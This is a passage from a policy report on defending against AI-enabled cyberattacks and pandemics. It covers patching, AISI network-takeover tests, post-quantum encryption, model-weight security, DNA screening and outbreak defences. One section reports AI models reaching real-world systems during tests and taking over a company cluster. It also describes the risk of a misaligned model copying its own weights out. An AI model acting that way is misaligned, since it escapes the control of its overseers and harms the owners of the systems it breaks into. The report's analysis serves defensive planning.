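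Companies that repair their own code patch flaws much faster than volunteers do. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to these firms not having to go through volunteers and coordinated disclosure. The comparison is loose, because the tool also writes proposed fixes and the flaws may have been easier to fix. It still suggests that patching depends heavily on having staff with the time and authority to change the code.

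Automatic patching can mean that AI writes the repair or that machines install it without human involvement. AI-written repairs are already practical. In August 2025, in the final of a contest run by the US research agency DARPA, automated systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 a task. Maintainers still have to check that a patch works and breaks nothing else. Automatic installation shortens the 87 days most directly, and phones and browsers have used it for years. It is harder to use on a factory controller or a bank's core systems, where a failed update can do as much damage as an attack.

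While organisations wait for patches, they can limit what an attacker can do with an unpatched flaw. Anthropic recommends stricter default settings, a second proof of identity at login, and complete logs, none of which depends on a particular patch arriving in time.

In older languages such as C and C++, a programming error can let a program read or overwrite memory that it should not touch, and attackers can use this to take control of the machine. Memory-safe languages such as Rust rule out most of these memory errors before the program runs. They would have prevented many of the flaws that Glasswing found, since most of the flaws that Anthropic has published in detail are memory errors.

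Google tested this approach on Android, its operating system for phones, by writing much of the new code in memory-safe languages while leaving most of the old code alone. Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Google later reported that the share had fallen below 20%, and that its Rust code had about a thousandth as many memory-safety flaws per line as its C and C++ code. This evidence is unusually good because it comes from a huge product in ordinary use, although Google made other security improvements over the same years.

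Google explained that most memory flaws are in new code and that old code gets safer as people find and repair its flaws. That made it reasonable not to rewrite old code. This reasoning is weaker now that models such as Mythos Preview are finding serious flaws in mature software such as Linux and OpenSSL. AI programming may make it affordable to rewrite more old code, but rewriting can introduce new mistakes, so the new code needs testing too.

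Rust would not have prevented the wolfSSL flaw. The program failed to check certificates properly, a logic error that a programmer can make in any language. Formal verification can catch such errors. Programmers write an exact mathematical description of what the software must do, then prove that the code always does it. In 2009, researchers completed such a proof for seL4, the small core of an operating system. It had about 8,700 lines of C code, and the work took around 20 person-years, including building the necessary tools.

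AI can now write much of a long proof, so seL4 is a poor guide to how much work verification takes today. But people still have to describe correctly what a program should do. A proof that the program matches its description doesn't protect against forged certificates if nobody thought to require that the program reject them. Verification therefore works better for small components with clear jobs, such as checking identities or keeping one program from interfering with another, than for a whole hospital records system.

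In the two-case test, patching published flaws helps mostly in the aligned case, because criminals with obedient AI often reuse flaws that others have found. A capable misaligned model could search for new ones. Memory-safe code and verification help more against such a model because they remove flaws that nobody has discovered, but Android took five years to make most of its progress on memory safety. Developers who want that protection by the end of the decade have to start writing new code in memory-safe languages now, while maintainers work through the backlog of known flaws.

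## Keeping essential services, encryption and AI models secure

Software will contain exploitable flaws for years even if developers work quickly, so operators of essential services have to plan for attackers who get in. The best public evidence of what an AI attacker could do comes from tests in which models attack simulated networks built by AISI.

### What the network tests measured

AISI's easier network, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed all the steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a later version also took over a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts. Such systems run pumps, turbines and other machinery, so this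 result is more worrying for utilities such as water companies than the first.

Zero Energy, which two OpenAI models compromised in every completed run, is a much harder network. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. It imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research, with separate zones for office work, administration and research, and a dedicated workstation for administrators. The testers told the models to gain control of the research zone and gave them no other information (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

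Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

The conditions of the test affect what these numbers imply.

| Condition | Implication |
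|---|---|
| Safeguards off | The result applies to someone with an unguarded model of equal ability, not to an ordinary customer |
| No active defenders | Automatic protection ran, but nobody investigated alerts or expelled the intruder |
| Extra starting access | A setup error let the models skip a stage that a real intruder would have to complete |
| Older patches, and one Windows protection off | A fully updated network would be harder to break into |
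| Small network without cloud services, real users or old equipment | Real companies have defences that this one lacked, but also more weak points |

Most of these conditions helped the models, but no human expert guided them. AISI expects that better tools, larger budgets or human guidance could improve the results.

OpenAI reports that Astra, with safeguards on, refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone making 20 attempts would have an 83% chance of getting at least one answer. But a whole attack needs many answers, and OpenAI monitors high-risk accounts.

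Some targets still resist AI attacks. The security firm Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that, in tests on real software and hardware, the model solved 39% of the challenges rated hard and none of those rated elite. But an attacker doesn't need a high success rate when attempts are this cheap. If an attack costing $168 worked on only 1% of companies, each success would cost $16,800 on average, far less than many ransom demands.

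Criminals are already using weaker AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has seen a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The agency attributes them largely to widely available hacking tools combined with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. None of the attacks used a new kind of weakness, so basic precautions still help. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC predicts AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years.

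### Planning for a breach

Estonia has planned for such attacks for longer than most countries, having suffered the first cyberattack on a national scale in 2007. *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg et al., 2026) sets out a doctrine for the AI era from a group of Estonian officials, executives and academics. The doctrine aims to make attacks "non-decisive", so that an incident does not grow into a crisis and attackers lose more than they gain. It does not promise to keep every attacker out.

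The first step is to designate a "Minimum Viable State", the handful of functions whose loss would endanger lives, the financial system, public order or the working of the state. The government then rehearses a fallback for each. The list has to be short so that it settles what to restore first. It also has to include what those functions depend on. If pensions are on the list, the banks that pay them and the system that identifies pensioners must be too. Raieste and colleagues propose hardening a few such identity and trust services until breaking them takes more resources than attackers have.

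Other regulated organisations would have to meet a basic standard, and the services on the list a stricter one. A regulator could suspend an unsafe service or make it switch to its fallback. Using this power would be unpopular, since the regulator would definitely cause disruption in order to prevent disruption that might never happen. Raieste and colleagues recognise that the regulator needs the will to act as well as the authority.

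Separating networks limits how far an intruder can spread. A hospital, for example, can keep its scanners and drug pumps on a different network from its email. The Zero Energy result shows that separation may not be enough, because the models still reached the separate research zone. Every permitted connection between zones is a possible route for an intruder. A power station can remove some of these routes with a one-way link, which sends readings out to the office but physically cannot carry commands back.

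Manual fallback keeps a service going while its computers are down, and the longer recovery takes, the more of it the service needs. A town might use 100 units of water a day and have 240 in its reservoir. If the water plant's computers fail and staff can supply only 40 units a day by hand, the reservoir loses 60 a day and is empty after four days. If engineers need six days to restore the computers, the town will be short of water for the last two. The water company could close the gap by restoring the computers in four days, or by training enough staff to supply 60 units a day by hand, which would make the reservoir last six days.

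AI could weaken this fallback. Pendleton and colleagues expect it to gradually displace workers in critical infrastructure, leaving fewer chances for people to step in. If the water company replaced half its operators and could supply only 20 units by hand, the reservoir would last three days. The company would see the wage savings in its accounts every month but would notice the lost manual capacity only in an emergency.

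Pendleton and colleagues also point out that AI depends on data centres, electricity, water and telecommunications, while the companies that supply these are starting to depend on AI. A grid operator that relied on AI to restart the grid might be unable to do so because the data centre running the AI had no power. Someone therefore has to be able to restart part of the grid without AI. Pendleton and colleagues want such measures in place before AI becomes so embedded that adding them is too costly. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, creating cyber threats they have struggled with ever since.

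Companies need to practice restoring their systems because backups fail in ways that are hard to foresee. If an intruder goes unnoticed for 30 days and a company keeps only 14 days of backups, every copy dates from after the break-in, and restoring one may let the intruder back in. The company needs older copies kept offline, clean copies of its software, and a rehearsed order for restarting systems. Staff usually have to restore the login system first because they can't log in to the others without it.

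Defenders also need to act quickly during an attack. An attacker as fast as GPT-6.2 Astra could do much of its work overnight, while the only manager allowed to disconnect the network was asleep. Raieste and colleagues propose giving defenders legal authority in advance to act within hours, with a review afterwards. Handing this authority entirely to AI would be risky, because a false alarm could lead it to shut down a hospital's systems, just as an attacker could. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warns that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

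The doctrine is a proposal, not a law, and nobody has tested it against an AI attacker as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra. Its lead author works for Nortal, a technology company that sells to the public sector and may favour plans that involve buying more technology. Estonia is small, and a larger country would have many more organisations to coordinate. Still, rehearsed fallbacks are useful whatever causes the failure, even a botched software update, and they are among the few measures here that do not require guessing how capable the attacker will be. In the two-case test, they help against both criminals with obedient AI and a misaligned model, as long as the fallback does not rely on that model.

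### Replacing encryption before it fails

Practising for a failure of encryption won't let organisations undo it, because nobody can make a stolen secret private again. Public-key encryption lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key over a connection that others can monitor. Digital signatures use similar mathematics to let a phone check that an update comes from the phone's maker. Most current versions of both rely on problems, such as finding the prime factors of a huge number, that a large enough quantum computer could solve. Post-quantum cryptography relies on different problems that researchers expect to be too hard for quantum computers.

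The US standards agency, NIST, has approved new methods, including ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Replacing the old ones is slow because they are built into websites, payment terminals, identity cards, factory equipment and many other products, often without the owner's knowledge. R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) notes that the National Security Agency (NSA) therefore starts its six-step list with an inventory of where an organisation uses cryptography. Owners then have to update the systems that issue digital certificates and decide what to do about equipment that cannot be patched.

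The move is a good test of lead time because secrets and signatures have different deadlines. Adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications, the NSA warns in DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*, and can store them until they are able to read them. A message is therefore at risk if

years it must stay secret > years until someone can break the encryption

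A medical record that a hospital sends today may need to stay private for 20 years. If attackers can break its encryption ten years from now, anyone who kept a copy can read it for the last ten of those years. If the hospital takes four years to switch to stronger encryption, every such record it sends in the meantime is also exposed. Finishing a year sooner would protect a year's worth of records, but not those that attackers have already copied.

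A slow switch is less risky for signatures, because a forged update is useful only if phones still trust the old method when attackers learn to forge it. A four-year switch would finish well before a break in year ten. If the break came in year three, attackers would have a year to pass off their own software as the manufacturer's. Equipment that nobody can update would stay vulnerable for longer. After the same break, a satellite launched this year with fixed encryption and a 15-year life would be vulnerable for its remaining 12 years.

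Governments had already shortened their timetables before the latest discoveries. An executive order earlier in 2026 moved the deadline for US federal agencies from 2035 to 2030, and Google had set a target of 2029. A separate rule requires new purchases for US national security systems to use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. This is particularly useful because it stops the stock of old equipment from growing while owners replace what they have.

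Two sets of AI discoveries then came out within a week, and people easily confused them. On 30 November, Anthropic published research on lattices, the mathematical structures on which ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely. The research described no practical way to break either standard, but Anthropic said it was "somewhat less confident" in their mathematics over the long run. On 2 December, the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed weaknesses in some cryptography already in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026).

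Early coverage, including Greg Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026), linked this warning to the lattice research. Readers could have concluded that the new standards were the problem and that they should wait for better ones. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI corrected this account in a joint statement. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found weaknesses that are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies brought forward their own switch to quantum-resistant encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier.

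That is the clearest change of deadline to follow from the discoveries, and it is strong evidence that the two companies take them seriously. Outsiders cannot judge the danger because the companies have not named the algorithms or published their methods. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) writes that, as he understands it, the experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly.

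This advice makes sense because the quantum threat already justified the move, and AI has made it harder to predict when encryption might be broken. Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, recommends that organisations with sensitive data or critical systems move faster, but that most others take a "measured approach" while they improve their general security. A small firm without offline backups probably has more to fear from ransomware than from broken encryption. Hurried changes can also cause outages, as the rushed patches of November probably did.

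The lattice research is a reason to build systems that can switch encryption algorithms without being wholly rebuilt, an ability engineers call crypto-agility. Some systems also combine an old and a new method, so that an attacker has to break both. Once an organisation has found all its encryption and made it replaceable, it has done most of the work for any later change of algorithm.

### Theft of model weights

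Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to their cryptographic findings, but the models that made the discoveries could probably make them again for somebody else. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who steals a copy can run the model on their own chips. The thief can train the model to stop refusing requests, and the developer can't monitor or stop its use. AISI's tests with safeguards off roughly indicate what a stolen model could do.

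Theft would undo preparations that depend on controlling who gets a model first. If a new model were stolen on its first day, defenders would lose the kind of head start that Project Glasswing gave them. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei proposes would not bind a foreign laboratory that had stolen the model.

The best argument for securing model weights is that it gives other defences time to work. One objection is that open-weight models soon catch up at cyber tasks, so theft may bring the danger forward by only a few months. But plans often depend on those months, which organisations could use to install patches and hospitals to test their fallbacks.

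*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, identifies 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting software to bribing staff. It defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop, and it remains a common reference for how much protection a company needs.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough resources of that attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
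| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency in a standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues thought that companies would probably need government help to reach the fifth level. The attackers in the table relied on people for skilled work. With an unguarded model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, an attacker could now run about 60 attacks like Astra's on Zero Energy for $10,000, at $168 each. Defences that could stop a lone professional in 2024 may therefore no longer do so. A thief could also use a stolen model to attack other AI companies, which could make the next theft easier.

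Companies have improved their security since 2024, but outsiders have little evidence of how much. In May 2025, Anthropic adopted protections meant to stop criminal groups but not a state determined to steal from it specifically, which is roughly RAND's third level. OpenAI says it has scaled up its security controls for models that may meet its "Critical" threshold, which covers AI that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. In their December statement, Anthropic and OpenAI say they have tightened security around their most capable models, but they do not describe the controls or claim a RAND level.

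The incidents of summer 2026 are less reassuring. Besides the OpenAI models that took over a company cluster, models from Google, Anthropic and Meta reached real-world systems during security tests. In most of these cases, the models got in through basic means such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. The incidents suggest that companies should not assume they could stop a capable state from stealing model weights, though they don't prove that a thief could succeed. They also suggest that companies have to guard against the model as well as outsiders, because a misaligned model that copied its own weights to outside servers would be much harder to shut down.

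Companies can help protect a model's weights by limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold them. If a model occupies 2 terabytes, a thief with an unrestricted 10-gigabit connection could copy it in about 27 minutes. If the machines could send out only 10 gigabytes a day, copying it would take 200 days, which would give the security team more time to notice. The limit is harder to set on servers that answer millions of users, because a thief can hide stolen data among the answers. It also doesn't stop an employee from walking out with a drive, so a company also needs physical security and a rule that no one can access the weights alone.

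## Limiting the harm from natural and engineered pandemics

Someone with a stolen model, or any other model without safeguards, could ask it about biology as well as hacking. Making a biological weapon takes knowledge that few people have, and AI may supply some of it by explaining technical research and suggesting why an experiment failed. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) concludes that language models can already give meaningful technical guidance on engineering pathogens.

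The physical barriers are harder for a chatbot to remove. An attacker still has to obtain materials and equipment, do delicate work by hand without becoming infected, and avoid attracting attention. Automation may eventually do some of this work. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents plan and run molecular biology experiments. But people built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals and dealt with some equipment failures. Its developers also did not test whether a novice could use it for anything dangerous.

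### How much AI helps novices

The largest public trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took place in the summer of 2025. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of the time, with safety filters off. For eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that stand in for the stages of making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

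AI did seem to help with parts of the work. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks and was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the chance of success, to 2.62. The range is this wide largely because only nine people finished the core tasks.

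In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts and found another cause for the result, which many people had taken as proof that hands-on skill is the real barrier. The models had often given wrong advice. In one task, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen the right materials, and 12 of them (21%) succeeded. The notebooks showed that only 29 had followed a plan that could have worked, which raises the success rate among them to 41%. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might find a larger effect.

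Novices gain far more on tasks that need only a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it. The study tested 10 people without a scientific background on written questions and 47 people with such a background on programming tasks. The models also outscore specialists. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, reports in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that the model scored about 61% on a test of solving problems in virology experiments, compared with 21.6% for human experts. That was only three points above GPT-6 Astra's score, and SecureBio found no sudden jump in biological ability.

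The laboratory result is less reassuring if people can learn the missing skills quickly. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that people can pick up basic techniques in weeks or months, and that only expert judgement takes years. They are probably right about individual techniques, but 144 of the 153 people in the trial failed to finish the core tasks in eight weeks with a fully equipped laboratory. Combining the techniques is evidently much harder than learning each one separately.

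People who already have some training may be a greater concern than novices. In a January 2026 interview with Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, the biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange said that AI gives such people the most dangerous help. Anthropic's own studies of biologists with doctorates found that a model released in early 2025 helped them little, but one released late that year helped them enough to come close to the company's threshold for critical risk. Moulange guessed that the chance of an AI-enabled viral pandemic in 2026 was 1–2%, and a group of forecasters gave a similar figure. Most of the defences below would also work against natural outbreaks, so the case for them does not depend on this estimate.

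### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order. These companies can screen each order by comparing it with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins and checking who the customer is. Screening is one of the few opportunities to stop an attack before a pathogen exists.

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that makes screening of synthetic DNA orders compulsory for part of the US market. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the main terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.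 The federal agency NIST will write the standards and test the screening tools. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding at once and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

Three months earlier, Harvard's Belfer Center had published *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a long review of American biosecurity. The new policy narrows several of the gaps the review identified.

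| Gap in August 2026 | Change in November | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Most screening ignored sequences shorter than 200 base pairs | Minimum of 50 nucleotides | Shorter sequences |
| Benchtop machines let laboratories print DNA without a supplier's checks | New machines must refuse jobs that a screening tool has not approved | Machines already in use |
| Screening was largely voluntary | Compulsory for purchases by federally funded researchers | Private companies, laboratories and individuals |
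| Screening relied on lists of known pathogens | NIST will maintain the list and the method for judging sequences | Unfamiliar sequences with dangerous functions |

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want screening tools to predict what a genetic sequence does, because a list of known pathogens cannot include a new one. They also want biosafety rules for commercial laboratories that run experiments for remote customers, because these laboratories could supply the practical skill that a customer lacks. Such rules currently apply to these laboratories only if they receive federal money.

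Biosecurity specialists mostly welcomed the policy. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) quotes Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who expects the policy to make misuse harder but considers the minimum length a loophole. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that manufacturers need not buy back or replace older benchtop machines, and that people can make dangerous pathogens without synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will get enough money to do so much in a short time.

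Nobody can count the attacks that screening has prevented, so the evidence comes from testing whether suppliers catch dangerous orders. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) write that their organisation, the funder Sentinel Bio, hopes that by 2030 more than 80% of suppliers will screen orders and customers, and 90% will correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Together, these figures would give about a 72% chance of stopping an order if the attacker chose a supplier at random, but no chance if the attacker knew which suppliers did not screen. Sentinel Bio therefore also wants policies to leave attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through.

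Monrad and colleagues acknowledge that technology may overtake this work. Screening only gene-length orders is no longer enough because of advances in DNA assembly, and many screening tools may need updates to cope with AI agents. They remain optimistic about the next generation of tools but say they would give screening a lower priority if it stopped being effective.

Screening costs little compared with a pandemic, but suppliers pay for it. As DNA gets cheaper to make, screening takes up a larger share of their budgets, and companies that screen have to compete with ones that don't. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues suggest tax refunds or subsidies. Moulange told Wiblin that an analysis by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, where he then worked, found compulsory screening worthwhile for Britain even if no other country adopted it.

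President Trump ordered a new policy in May 2025. The White House published it 15 months after the deadline, and it will take full effect in October 2027, 29 months after the order. The technology doesn't require such a long lead time, since many suppliers already took the same measure voluntarily. A future administration could also revise the policy.

A law would last longer and could cover everyone. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that scientists, security experts and former White House officials called in June for compulsory screening and record-keeping. In January, U.S. senators from both parties introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which would direct the Commerce Department to write binding rules. A similar bill is before the House, but neither has become law. NTI wants Congress to combine the two bills early in its next term. *Nucleic acid synthesis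 screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American rules to keep selling to American customers.

### Detecting outbreaks in wastewater

Infected people shed genetic material from viruses into sewers, often before they see a doctor. One sample from a treatment plant can cover hundreds of thousands of people, including those with no symptoms. According to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, wastewater testing during COVID-19 detected the virus four to seven days before clinical cases surged. If infections double every three and a half days, officials who learn of an outbreak a week earlier face one a quarter of the size.

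The US wastewater surveillance system covers about 47% of the population and cost about $500 million between 2021 and 2024, or roughly $3 per person covered over the four years. Covering everyone else would cost more per person, because the system began with large cities, where one plant serves many people.

The main weakness of pathogen surveillance is that it mostly uses tests for known pathogens, which could miss a new or engineered one. Metagenomic sequencing instead reads all the genetic material in a sample. A computer then looks for anything unfamiliar, or for any sequence that keeps becoming more common from week to week.

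Sewage monitoring can detect a new virus earlier if the laboratory reads more genetic material. Suppose the virus accounts for one in every 100 million genetic fragments in the sewage. A laboratory that reads 100 million fragments will find about one from the virus, which looks like noise. A laboratory that reads a billion will find about ten, and if the outbreak doubles every week, it will find about 20, 40 and 80 in the following weeks. That growth is much harder to dismiss, but reading ten times as many fragments costs more.

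The sequencing technology exists, so most of the time needed to set up a system goes into equipping laboratories, agreeing how to share data and recording what is normal at each site. Analysts can recognise an abnormal measurement only by comparing it with earlier ones from the same site, so a system built after an outbreak starts will be of limited use. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues find that American funding surges in a crisis and shrinks afterwards, and that the wastewater system's long-term funding is uncertain. They propose a dedicated multi-year fund and legal requirements for coverage and speed of detection. They also want strict privacy rules, including removing human genetic material from the data, because communities that fear surveillance may refuse to take part.

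### How partial measures combine

Once an outbreak is detected, the aim is to reduce the reproduction number, R, the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. If one measure cuts transmission by 40%, the next acts on the remaining 60%. Buterin estimated the combined effect of several defences by multiplying in the same way.

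Take three measures that cut transmission by 50%, 40% and 30%. Together they leave 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21 of it. For a disease with an R of 3,

3 × 0.21 = 0.63

and the outbreak dies out. For a more contagious disease with an R of 6,

6 × 0.21 = 1.26

and it keeps growing. A fourth measure that cut transmission by 25% would bring this down to about 0.95.

Even measures that fail to stop an outbreak can slow it greatly. Starting with 1,000 infected people, an R of 6 would lead to about 7.8 million new infections in the fifth round of transmission. An R of 1.26 would lead to about 3,200, and an R of 0.63 to about 100.

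These figures assume that the measures work independently and that everyone uses them fully. If each measure reached only half of the situations in which people infect one another, the cuts would be 25%, 20% and 15%, and R would fall from 3 to about 1.5 instead of 0.63. If the same half had all three protections and the other half had none, R would be higher, at about 1.8. A country with a few well-protected offices and many unprotected schools could therefore still have a large epidemic.

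### Stockpiled respirators

A respirator is a tight-fitting mask that filters the air its wearer breathes in. The common N95 type filters at least 95% of test particles, but some air leaks around the edges. US workplace rules assume that a properly fitted half-face respirator reduces exposure by 90%. At that rate, someone who wears one for only half the time they are exposed cuts their total exposure by 45%.

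Respirators work against any airborne pathogen, and people can start wearing them the day an alarm sounds. A government that cannot protect everyone could give them first to the workers who keep hospitals, power, water and food supplies running. Todd recommends large stockpiles for this purpose in *What would actually reduce AI risk*. The stockpiles would also support the manual fallback plans that essential services need for cyberattacks, since those plans depend on staff coming to work.

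The physical evidence for respirators is stronger than the evidence from trials. In Bangladesh, a trial in 600 villages increased the use of ordinary masks from 13% of people to 42%, and symptomatic COVID-19 infections fell by about 9%. In another trial, of about 1,000 health workers, around 9% of those with N95s caught COVID-19, compared with around 10% of those with surgical masks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Many probably caught it while wearing neither. The trials measured what happens when people wear masks some of the time in an ordinary epidemic. Workers facing a far deadlier disease would have more reason to keep a respirator on, so the trials are weaker evidence of how well respirators would protect them.

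A reusable rubber respirator costs about $30, so equipping 50 million essential workers would cost $1.5 billion. Giving each worker a new disposable respirator for each of 130 shifts would mean storing 6.5 billion of them, which would cost $3.25 billion at 50 cents each. If the reusable stock lasts ten years and the disposable stock five, the reusable respirators cost $150 million a year and the disposable ones $650 million. These prices are rough, and reusable respirators also need spare filters, cleaning and practice in fitting them.

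Buying a stockpile takes months even in normal times, and in 2020 every country was trying to buy at once. The US national stockpile held about 12 million medical N95s, some of them expired, while officials estimated that a severe pandemic would require 3.5 billion. The government had used much of its stock in the 2009 influenza pandemic and never fully replaced it. Disposable respirators typically last about five years, so any that governments bought in 2021 are expiring now. Hospitals can avoid some of this waste by using the oldest stock in daily work and replacing it, but they use far too few respirators to rotate a national reserve.

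Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend sustained funding for the capacity to supply protective equipment quickly. This is still only a recommendation. Even with that capacity, hospitals would need respirators in stock on the first day of a pandemic, because a factory might take three months to expand production.

### Cleaner indoor air

Unlike respirators, cleaner indoor air protects everyone in a room without their having to do anything. Airborne viruses build up in a room until fresh air, filters or ultraviolet light remove them as fast as people breathe them out. The level they reach is roughly inversely proportional to the rate of removal. For example, if ventilation replaces the air twice an hour and filters add the equivalent of four more changes an hour, the level falls to a third.

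A classroom of 200 cubic metres would need two portable filters, each cleaning 400 cubic metres of air an hour, to add four air changes an hour. At about $250 each, the filters would cost about $500, plus electricity and replacement filters. They do much less to protect two people talking face to face, because one breathes in what the other has just breathed out.

Far-ultraviolet light can clean the air much faster. Lamps at a wavelength of about 222 nanometres damage viruses and bacteria, but the outer layers of the skin and eyes absorb most of the light before it reaches living cells, so people can stay in the room, within exposure limits. In a room-sized chamber in Leeds, the lamps cut the level of airborne bacteria by about 98%, equivalent to 184 extra air changes an hour. The lamps also produce a little ozone, so rooms still need ventilation. Each lamp currently costs hundreds to thousands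 of dollars.

The evidence from occupied buildings is more mixed. In 1941, about 13% of susceptible pupils caught measles in Philadelphia-area schools with an older kind of ultraviolet lamp, compared with 54% in schools without lamps. Later school trials found much smaller effects, perhaps because children also caught measles on buses and at home. A recent Australian trial in care homes found no clear reduction in respiratory infections in its main comparison, but about 12% fewer in a secondary analysis. A 98% cut in airborne germs in a test chamber may therefore not produce anything close to a 98% cut in transmission across a city.

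Schools can install portable filters within weeks, while rebuilding ventilation across a country takes many years. Adoption is low because landlords would pay for cleaner air while tenants and their employers would get most of the benefit. The engineering society ASHRAE published a standard for controlling airborne infection in 2023, but it is not binding until a building code or a client adopts it. The Belfer Center's principal recommendations do not mention indoor air. This omission is surprising in a strategy based on resilience, because clean air is one of the few defences that would already be working before anyone noticed an attack.

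### Rapid vaccines

Vaccines train the immune system to recognise a pathogen before infection, and can end a pandemic that other measures have only slowed. Messenger RNA vaccines carry genetic instructions for making a harmless piece of the pathogen, so scientists can start designing one as soon as they have the pathogen's genetic sequence. Chinese scientists shared the sequence of the COVID-19 virus on 10 January 2020, and the first volunteer received Moderna's vaccine 66 days later. Britain approved the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine on 2 December. Testing and manufacturing took most of the time before approval.

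The Pfizer–BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine prevented about 95% of symptomatic cases in its main trial, and by one modelling estimate, COVID-19 vaccines prevented at least 14 million deaths worldwide in their first year. The US government spent about $18 billion on its programme to speed up vaccine development and production. Vaccines help only people who accept them, and acceptance depends partly on trust.

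CEPI, an international partnership that funds vaccines, aims to be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. That would be a large improvement, but an outbreak that doubled every five days would still grow about a millionfold in that time if enough people remained to infect. If respirators and cleaner air slowed the doubling time to 20 days, it would grow 32-fold. Even a very fast vaccine programme therefore depends on these simpler defences to limit the spread until a vaccine is ready.

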